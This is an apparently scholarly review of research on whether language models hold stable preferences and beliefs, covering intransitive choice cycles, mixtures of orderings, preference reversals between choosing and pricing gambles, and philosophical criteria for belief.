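| Price | A | B | C |
| Size | B | C | A |
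| Location | C | A | B |

If the model uses each criterion a third of the time, it picks A over B in two-thirds of calls (by price and location), B over C in two-thirds (by price and size), and C over A in two-thirds (by size and location). The majority choices form a cycle, although each ordering is coherent. The same can happen when a group votes, as the Marquis de Condorcet pointed out in the eighteenth century.

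Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether mixtures like this explain cycles in seven open-weight models. The models compared 50 items on each of four tasks: which joke was funnier, which of two people a self-driving car should sacrifice, which US city had more people, and which isotope had the longer half-life. Every pair appeared in both orders and four wordings, with random letters as labels.

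The researchers first checked whether a single noisy ordering could explain the choices. If all items are equally noisy, and A beats B 70% of the time while B beats C 80% of the time, A should beat C at least 80% of the time. In nearly every combination of model and task, the choices fell short of this rule by more than chance would produce. The shortfalls persisted when the wording and order stayed fixed. With the amount expected from chance subtracted, the typical average shortfall ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities to 9.2 points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas.

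Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ordering with independent, identically distributed noise can explain the choices. But the Thurstone model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted allows some items to be noisier than others, so it can break the same rule. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with standard deviations of 0.2, 0.2 and 3. A beats B more than 99.9% of the time but beats C only 75% of the time, even though all three are on one scale.

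Cycles in the majority choices are better evidence against a single scale than the shortfalls are. Unequal noise cannot produce a cycle, because the option with the higher average always wins more than half the time. Some of GPT-OSS 20B's choices did form a cycle. It usually sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

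#### How many orderings?

In the researchers' alternative, each choice either comes from one of up to five Bradley–Terry scales, picked at random, or, with some probability, is a coin flip. The table shows the effective number of orderings for each model and task, which is 1 if one ordering accounts for everything and 2 if two contribute equally. An asterisk marks estimates that the fitting procedure did not settle on reliably.

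| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | Cities | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 1.6* | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 3.5* | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 3.0* |

For comparison, human answers to the moral dilemmas had an effective number of 2.6. The largest component, with 59% of the weight, protected children and pregnant women. Another 26% protected doctors and executives at their expense, and the remaining 15% followed neither pattern. Gemma 4 31B's single ordering resembled the largest human component.

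The orderings may not be competing sets of values, although Chawla and colleagues describe a "parliament of thoughts". Some models needed several orderings even for city populations, where there is only one right answer. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one. The true position is 19th, so this looks like inconsistent recall of one fact. On the moral dilemmas, the components for Gemma 3 12B had no clear moral interpretation.

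The researchers then left out a fifth of the item pairs at a time and predicted the missing choices. In most combinations of model and task, the mixture did at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry scale. The improvement was largest for the moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and cities. A large effective number of orderings therefore doesn't by itself show that the extra orderings are useful. Puzzlingly, the mixture gave all the weight to one ordering for Gemma 4 31B's moral choices, even though those choices broke the rule for a single noisy ordering.

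Nothing links the choices made in separate calls, so nobody can tell which ordering produced a particular answer. An even mixture of one ordering and its exact reverse would give 50% for every pair, as coin flips would. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that noise affecting several items together could look like multiple orderings.

### Tests of economic axioms

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, tested transitivity without estimating the orderings. They used sets of five similar gambles from experiments on people. One set ranged from a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. They tested ten versions of Llama 2 and 3 on five sets of gambles in six formats, collecting 60,000 choices in all. For each version, they checked whether the choices fitted a single majority ordering and whether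 they fitted a mixture of orderings.

Only 11 of 600 tests showed clear evidence of a violation, 10 of them against the mixture. All 11 involved versions trained to chat or follow instructions rather than base models. This doesn't necessarily mean the base models had better-organised preferences, because a model that chooses at random picks each gamble half the time, which satisfies both conditions.

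In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) added tests that a model choosing at random would fail. Twelve models chose between investment portfolios described by their expected return and standard deviation. The models answered with a single letter and no reasoning. The table shows the range of average scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Requirement | Lowest score | Highest score |
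|---|---|---|
| Prefer a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Make transitive choices among three portfolios | 0.857 | 1.000 |
| Keep the same odds between two portfolios when a worse third one is added | 0.122 | 0.920 |
| Choose equally often between two identical portfolios | 0.000 | 0.836 |

The models nearly always ranked the portfolios consistently once the researchers had averaged out the effect of position. The strength of their preferences was much less stable. Gemma 4 31B scored 0.122 on the third test, which corresponds to the odds changing by a factor of about 15. That would turn an even choice into a 94% preference, but would hardly matter if the odds were already 1,000 to 1. The lowest scores with identical portfolios came from models that almost always picked the same position. The researchers point out that this does no harm when the portfolios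 are identical, though the same habit could decide choices between portfolios that are nearly equal in value.

Buchanan and Foster also fitted one utility scale to each model's choices. They assumed that a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in percent, has a value of

μ − β × (σ² + μ²),

where a higher β means more aversion to risk. All twelve models were risk-averse, with β between about 0.003 and 0.011. Consider a portfolio that returns 10% with a standard deviation of 20%, and another that returns 12% with a standard deviation of 30%. At β = 0.003 the second is worth more (8.9 against 8.5), while at 0.004 the first is (8.0 against 7.8). For the seven open-weight models, this formula explained 89% to 98% of the variation in how strongly they favoured one portfolio over another. One scale can therefore describe most of a model's choices even if the model fails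 exact tests of consistency.

### Transitivity in moral judgments

Moral choices were less orderly in *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026), which had five models judge which of two acts was morally worse. Each act violated one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for others' physical well-being. The acts were grouped into six levels of severity and presented in two orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 overall. The researchers switched reasoning off and read the choice probabilities from the first token of the answer.

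| Requirement | Sets that met it |
|---|---|
| The majority choices fit one ordering | 36 of 60 |
| Every choice follows that ordering at least 90% of the time | 8 of 60 |
| The probabilities fit some mixture of orderings | 13 of 60 |

The first figure, the share of sets that fit one ordering, would be only 0.24% if the majority choice between each pair of seven options were random. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of its 12 sets fitting an ordering. In 6 of those 10, its choices followed the ordering at least 90% of the time.

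However, the ranking often depended on which act came first. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity, reversing the presentation order changed the ranking or the pattern of violations. For one group of acts, Grok ranked the violation of physical care worst in one order and second least bad in the other.

#### Why so few sets fit a mixture

The third result appears to contradict Chawla and colleagues. With three options, the condition behind it is that the probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A add up to at most 200%. Any mixture of orderings meets this condition because a single ordering can satisfy at most two of the three preferences. The apartments are exactly at this limit, since each of the three probabilities is two-thirds.

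A model can fail this test even if its choices almost always follow one ordering. Suppose it picks A over B 99% of the time, B over C 99% of the time, and A over C 97% of the time. It then picks C over A 3% of the time, and 99%, 99% and 3% add up to 201%, just above the 200% limit. No mixture of orderings produces exactly these probabilities, although the model follows the order A, B, C at least 97% of the time on each pair. Some of the 47 failures could be this small.

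Wasson and colleagues ask whether any mixture fits exactly, while Chawla and colleagues ask whether a mixture predicts better than one Bradley–Terry scale. A mixture can predict better and still fit imperfectly, so both findings can be right. The failures to fit exactly count against the idea that the models only sampled from several orderings, but they don't show that a single scale would predict the choices better.

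#### What averaging can hide

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models passed both the majority test and the mixture test. Their rankings were very similar, with physical care first and loyalty last. But the averaged rankings for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok did not match those from any of their individual sets. Gemini's average fitted a mixture even though none of its 12 sets did.

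Averaging over presentation order is a sensible way to reduce position bias. Averaging over severity is harder to defend, because a model may reasonably rank the principles differently for different acts. The averaged ranking then describes a general tendency that may not predict any particular set of choices. The utility scale in *Utility Engineering* also averages over presentation order, but it assigns utilities to specific outcomes rather than broad principles.

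### Why the results need not clash

The belief study could not have found a cycle, because the researchers never asked a model to compare two cases. Each prompt concerned a single patient, player or experiment, and they inferred the order of the cases from the fitted numbers, which always gives a transitive order. Chawla and colleagues asked for direct comparisons, where the basis of comparison can change from pair to pair.

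The latent-belief model also allows answers to differ in scale, since each prompt has its own threshold and slope. The dollar-value audit by Ford and colleagues did not. If the dollar differences a language model gave in direct comparisons were always exactly half those implied by its single-item valuations, one hidden scale would predict both sets of answers perfectly, but the audit would still find a disagreement wherever the language model had a preference. The two sets of answers would contain the same information about which flight is better but conflict about how much more to pay for it.

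Concordance can also be high despite mistakes about close cases, just as some judges ranked texts well even though they changed their verdicts on close pairs. Cycles are most likely among options of similar value, where small changes in noise or emphasis can decide the choice.

The studies also used different models and conditions. The belief study's best results came from its most capable models when they were allowed to reason. Chawla and colleagues tested open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters, and Wasson and colleagues switched reasoning off. The subject may also matter, since a yes-or-no fact calls for one probability while a moral dilemma involves several considerations. But the cycles in judgments of city populations show that factual questions can produce inconsistent orderings too.

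Researchers could connect the studies directly by asking the same models which of two patients is more likely to have kidney disease, using patients for whom the models' latent beliefs have already been estimated. If one hidden number governs both kinds of answer, the models should usually pick the patient with the higher latent belief, and majority cycles should be no more common than chance would produce. If there are more cycles than that, the number that predicts the models' judgments of single patients does not fully explain how they compare two.

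## What the reversals imply about stable beliefs and preferences

One hidden number predicts most of what the strongest models answer about a patient, yet capable models also choose one gamble and put the higher price on another. Someone might conclude from such reversals that models have no stable preferences. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. If a model has a stable preference between two gambles, it favours the same gamble in every equivalent question about them.
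2. Choosing between the gambles and pricing them are equivalent questions.
3. Models systematically favour the P-bet when choosing and the $-bet when pricing.
4. So models have no stable preference between these gambles.

The evidence for the reversals is good at low reasoning settings and weaker at high ones, where a stable preference with noisy prices could produce much of the pattern. The argument that reversals rule out a stable preference is weakest in assuming that such a preference would always show in the answers. A model can make mistakes when it turns whatever preference it has into a choice or a price.

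Suppose a model values an 80% chance of $15 (the P-bet) at $12 and a 20% chance of $60 (the $-bet) at $11. It chooses according to these values, but when it names a price it adds 5% of the top prize. It will choose the P-bet but price it at $12.75 and the $-bet at $14, even though its values haven't changed. A second model that has no values for gambles, and goes by the odds when choosing and by the prize when pricing, would reverse on this pair too. A reversal shows that either the model has no stable preference or something distorts its preference on the way to the answer, but we can't tell which from the reversal alone.

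Testing new gambles and wordings could help distinguish the two models. If subtracting 5% of the top prize makes prices agree with choices across these new cases, stable values with a pricing bias are a good explanation. The supposed stable values explain very little if every wording needs its own correction.

The argument is also narrow. Even if it showed that a model has no stable preferences between gambles with similar expected values, it would not follow that the model has no stable belief about whether Paris is in France.

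### A stable state behind imperfect answers

Smolin and Wilder's *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* provides the best evidence that models have stable states and report them imperfectly. In the strongest models, one latent belief predicted the answers to 16 different prompts. Weaker models' bets and probabilities often conflicted, but their answers still tended to rise and fall together from case to case. The paper therefore suggests that even weaker models can have degrees of belief. They may not hold these beliefs as probabilities, and may convert them into numbers differently in each format.

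A belief can be stable without being stored, so evidence that a model constructs its answers while responding doesn't by itself show that they are unstable. The patients in that study were presumably new to the models, so each call had to produce its own estimate, and the estimates largely agreed. Similarly, a person who works out 17 × 24 on two different days will get 408 both times without remembering the first answer.

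Chawla and colleagues found cycles in the majority choices of GPT-OSS 20B, which counts against this reading. The evidence for latent beliefs also comes entirely from yes-or-no facts, and a model could have stable estimates of risk without stable preferences.

### Preferences built by the question

If a model has no preference until someone asks, the wording and format of the question can help determine what it prefers. Models' hotel choices fit this description fairly well. When Reusens and colleagues paraphrased their prompts, the estimated values of hotel features varied widely.

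A model's answers may be consistent even when they don't reflect a stable belief. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a guessing game in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*. They gave models ten numbers, told them to pick one secretly, and had another model try to identify it with yes-or-no questions. After each turn, the researchers copied the conversation and asked in the copy which number the model had picked. GPT-4o, running at temperature 0, changed its number in an average of 43% of turns, and at least once in every game, but a third model checked the transcripts and found no contradictions in its answers. The other models, all from 2025, also changed their numbers in nearly every game, and kept the same number only when the conversation stated it.

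Anyone who read GPT-4o's side of the game would assume that it had a number in mind, so coherent answers don't prove that a model has a stable state. However, a secret number is a harder test than a preference. The model can re-evaluate a gamble from the odds and the prize, but it has no way to work out its earlier pick again, because nothing about the ten numbers favours one over the others.

Slama and colleagues found that a ranking from forced choices between entities predicted which requests for donation advice the models refused. This is evidence against the view that questions build a model's preferences, because a ranking built by one kind of question should be of little use in a very different situation. Experimenters could also test this view with a method from the debate about human preferences, starting some sessions with high prices and others with low ones to see whether the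 final values differ.

### Several coherent perspectives

Chawla and colleagues suggest that training gives a model many points of view. The model learns first from text by millions of authors whose values conflict, then from feedback by many raters who may apply different standards to the same answer. It might draw on a cautious outlook in one call and a bold one in the next.

They claim only that models behave as if they had several orderings, and do not address the mechanism. They also mention that cycles can arise when a chooser compares options on several dimensions.

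If the model takes a single perspective in each call, its answers within a call should fit together better than answers from different calls, even on unrelated subjects. When it picks the safer gamble, for example, it should also recommend the safer surgery in the same call. If caution in one answer does not predict caution in the next, "perspective" is just another name for variation between answers. Testing this requires asking several questions in one call, and they must differ enough that the model is not simply matching what it has already written.

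Perspectives also can't explain every inconsistency. Most sets of moral comparisons in Wasson and colleagues' study did not exactly fit any mixture of orderings, although some may have come close.

### Imitation without attitudes

A model's answers could also reverse because people's do, even if the model has no preferences of its own. Murray Shanahan expressed the underlying doubt in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), arguing that a bare language model doesn't really know anything because all it does is predict sequences. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) examine the related idea that models transmit what people have written, as libraries and printing presses do. They argue that even a new sentence from a model may inherit its meaning from human text, though they also raise a separate challenge to the idea. If models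 are like libraries, a reversal is no more a contradiction than a library holding one book that recommends safe bets and another that puts high prices on long shots.

*Mimicry without understanding* provides some of the strongest evidence for imitation, although it tested only two older models, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5. The models read that people preferred one of two equally valuable currencies, then chose between a lottery with equal chances of paying 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas and a sure amount in one currency. When the sure amount was 10, which currency people preferred affected the choice in 37.5% of runs. When the sure amount was 5, following people's preference would have halved the average payout, and the share fell to 17.0%.

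Although it may be sensible to assume that people have some reason for preferring a currency, the effect was about as large when the prompt said that people had picked 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas. This doesn't show that they preferred Tenits, since 12 units are worth more than 11. GPT-4o still inferred that people preferred the currency they had picked in every run the researchers reviewed.

Another experiment tested whether research on a bias can produce that bias in a model. The researchers gave models the abstract of one of three meta-analyses of loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains, and then had them accept or refuse coin-toss bets. GPT-4o gave losses 1.79 times the weight of gains after the abstract that reported the strongest loss aversion in people, 1.04 times after the one that reported the weakest, and 1.09 times without an abstract. The researchers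 conclude that papers about biases can become self-fulfilling prophecies. However, the prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided, so they may have been following that instruction.

A model that learned everything by predicting text could still have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply to Shanahan that the goal a system is trained on does not determine how the system achieves it. Evolution favoured people who left more descendants, and in the process people came to track the truth. A model might likewise track what is true because this helps it predict text.

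Copying also can't fully explain the reversals if models copy less when they would lose more by it. The newest models that Mikaelson and colleagues tested valued small gambles at close to their expected value, which suggests calculation more than imitation. It would be strong evidence against imitation if models kept reversing in the usual direction after a prompt led them to predict that people do the opposite.

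### Separating mispricing from cycles

Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman's preset-cash test could narrow down the explanations for models' preference reversals, as it did for people's. Suppose a model usually chooses the P-bet, but prices it at $11 on average and the $-bet at $14. An experimenter picks an amount between the two prices, say $12.50, and asks the model in separate calls to choose between $12.50 and each bet. The table shows three invented results.

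| Result | Chooses P-bet over $-bet | Chooses $-bet over $12.50 | Chooses $12.50 over P-bet | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The $-bet is overpriced | 90% | 15% | 80% | 185% |
| Cycle that a mixture can explain | 65% | 65% | 65% | 195% |
| Cycle that no mixture can explain | 90% | 80% | 80% | 250% |

In the top row, the model usually chooses the cash over the P-bet and the P-bet over the $-bet. Those choices are consistent, so the problem is the $14 price it puts on the $-bet, which it usually gives up for $12.50. In the other two rows, the majority choices form a cycle. A mixture of coherent orderings can produce the middle row, where the three percentages total at most 200%, but not the bottom row, where they total more.

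An experimenter can ask a model each question hundreds of times and use the percentage of times it gives each answer, whereas the human version of the test has to rely on individual answers. The experimenter can also replace the single cash amount with a range of amounts, find the sum for which the model gives up the bet half the time, and subtract it from the stated price. If that sum is $10.50 for the $-bet, the model overprices the bet by $3.50 relative to its own choices.

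A result like the top row would fit stable values and a distorted pricing step. It would not prove that explanation, because a model could also construct each choice from scratch using a consistent rule. A result like the bottom row would count against both a single stable ordering and a mixture of stable orderings.

The gamble experiment in *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* did not include choices between a gamble and a preset amount of cash, and Mikaelson and colleagues' experiments did not include prices. Collecting both with the same models and gambles would provide all the data the test needs.

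### How much inconsistency a belief can survive

Whether an inconsistent model has beliefs depends partly on what a belief is. Smolin and Wilder quote Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's version of interpretationism, which holds that a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when we can predict its actions sufficiently well by assuming that it is rational and has them. This definition sets no limit on the number of inconsistencies, but each one makes the predictions worse.

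Suppose a model picks the P-bet in 80% of choices but gives it the higher price in only 30% of comparisons. The hypothesis that it rationally prefers the P-bet correctly predicts 80% of the choices and 30% of the price comparisons. If both count equally, the average is 55%, barely better than guessing. Adding the hypothesis that the model overprices long shots correctly predicts 70% of the price comparisons, which raises the average to 75%. But the model then no longer looks fully rational, so an interpretationist has to decide how many such corrections to allow.

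Predicting a model's answers well by attributing beliefs and desires to it may not be enough to show that it has them either. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) contrasts pure interpretationism, under which a system has a belief if it can be interpreted as having it, with versions that add conditions. The pure version might imply that thermometers have beliefs and desires. Philosophers such as Daniel Dennett avoid this by requiring that talk of beliefs and desires explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact. For models that become consistent by multiplying prizes by probabilities, "it calculates expected value" may explain their answers just as well as "it wants more money", in which case their consistency is little reason to credit them with a desire.

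Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model instead. They are sceptical about finding stable beliefs from behaviour alone, partly because a model cannot collect its winnings from a bet and might not care about money if it could. They propose four criteria for an internal representation to count as belief-like:

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right about matters on which the model should know the truth.
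- **Coherence:** it roughly obeys logic or the rules of probability, and does not change when a sentence is reworded.
- **Uniformity:** researchers can read it in the same way across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on it to produce its output.

A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree. Herrmann and Levinstein don't expect perfect coherence, since people aren't perfectly coherent either but are coherent enough for theories of belief to be useful.

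Because these criteria apply to the representation and not directly to the answers, a model could satisfy them and still show reversals. It might have one coherent estimate that gets distorted when it writes a price. Researchers could check for this by finding an internal quantity that predicts both the choices and the prices, altering it, and seeing whether both kinds of answer change. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a similar test of whether a model uses a representation. If researchers push a model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, and the model then recommends a newspaper for a walk in the rain, the representation was probably guiding its advice.

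Methods that read beliefs from a model's internal states can also give inconsistent results. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier examined classifiers that separated true statements from false ones with more than 80% accuracy on a set of common facts. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The classifiers had evidently learned to detect a feature that only correlated with truth in the original sentences. The methods are several years old, but the results show that internal measurements can depend on wording as much as stated answers do.

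*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein) treats internal representations and dispositions to act as separate parts of the question of whether a model has a mind. Reversals are mainly evidence about dispositions. They make it harder to say what a model is disposed to do in general, but they don't settle what it represents.

If reversals were enough to show that models have no preferences, they would show the same about people. Most of the students who chose the P-bet in Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment later reversed, yet few people would conclude that those students had no preferences about anything. This comparison doesn't establish that models have preferences, because we have other evidence about people, who may save for years to buy a house or give up a well-paid job to live near their children.

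### Where the comparison with people breaks down

A person who gives matching answers may be remembering the earlier one. A model in stateless calls cannot do this, so agreement between its calls is better evidence of a common source than the same agreement in a person. Disagreement is also weaker evidence that the model is irrational, because neither call had access to the other's answer. Lichtenstein and Slovic could confront students with their own reversals, but a model can respond to its reversal only if an experimenter puts both answers into one prompt. Its response then shows how it handles a contradiction within a prompt, but not what it would have preferred in the original calls.

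Models are also easier to measure because every conversation starts from the same state. Researchers can ask a model the same question a thousand times and see the whole distribution of answers, while O'Donoghue and colleagues had to make assumptions about the errors in people's answers. Repeating the question makes it easier to tell whether a reversal reflects a real difference between response modes. It is less helpful for telling whether the difference is important, because with enough calls even a gap of a few cents becomes statistically clear. The answers are also evidence about only the one wording tested.

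The economists' objection to the payment schemes in human experiments applies less to language models, which aren't paid, unless the prompt describes such a scheme. But without payment, experimenters also lose their usual way of encouraging careful answers. A prompt can tell a model to maximise its winnings, but the test then partly measures how well the model follows instructions.

The biggest difference may be that models were probably trained on text about preference reversals, while the students of 1971 almost certainly hadn't read about them. When a model reproduces the human pattern, we can't infer that it weighs odds and prizes as people do, since it may have learned the pattern from descriptions of it. A model that shows no reversals is just as hard to interpret, because it may have recognised a famous experiment and given the textbook answer.

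Departures from human behaviour are more informative than matches with it. For example, the reasoning models that Tak and colleagues tested tended to set selling prices below their buying prices, which straightforward imitation of people would not lead them to do.

### Facts and preferences

A model's beliefs about facts are probably steadier than its preferences. A model learns the same number from every accurate text about the population of Denver, but it learns conflicting judgments from texts about which joke is funnier. The successful predictions from latent beliefs also concerned questions with right answers. Of the four tasks in Chawla and colleagues' study, moral dilemmas needed the most orderings, an average of 2.8 across the seven models.

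The other three tasks fit this pattern less well. The average was 2.4 for the half-lives of isotopes, 2.3 for city populations and 2.0 for jokes. Four of the 28 estimates behind these averages are unreliable, but the models clearly did not always have one ordering for factual questions and several for matters of taste. Preferences can also be stable. In Slama and colleagues' experiment, the models' forced rankings closely matched their donation advice.

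A model's belief about a fact can also look firmer than it is. *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collected 995 questions that Qwen3-30B had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When misleading context was added to the prompts, the model's accuracy fell to 33.8%. For example, it always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, until it saw other agents agree that it was Jacob Palis. Getting the same answer every time a question is repeated is therefore a poor guide to how well that answer will hold up against misleading context.

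Changing an answer under such pressure isn't always a mistake. A reasonable person may also change their mind if several apparently independent people agree on another name. What matters is whether the model changes its answer more easily when it has less reason to be confident.

The model's answers were somewhat more stable when it could support them with related facts. Xu and colleagues tested this by also asking about such facts, including other details of Viana's career. In a milder test with misleading peers, Qwen3's accuracy fell by 17.6 points on the third or so of questions with the best-supported answers and by 28.8 points on the third with the worst-supported ones. For the version that reasons before answering, the falls were 11.3 and 22.6 points.

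How well an answer connects with the rest of what a model knows may therefore matter as much as whether it concerns a fact. This resembles Fischhoff's distinction between people's articulated values and their basic ones. To compare facts and preferences fairly, an experimenter would have to match them for difficulty. For example, two equally funny jokes are better matched with two cities of almost equal population than with New York and Denver.
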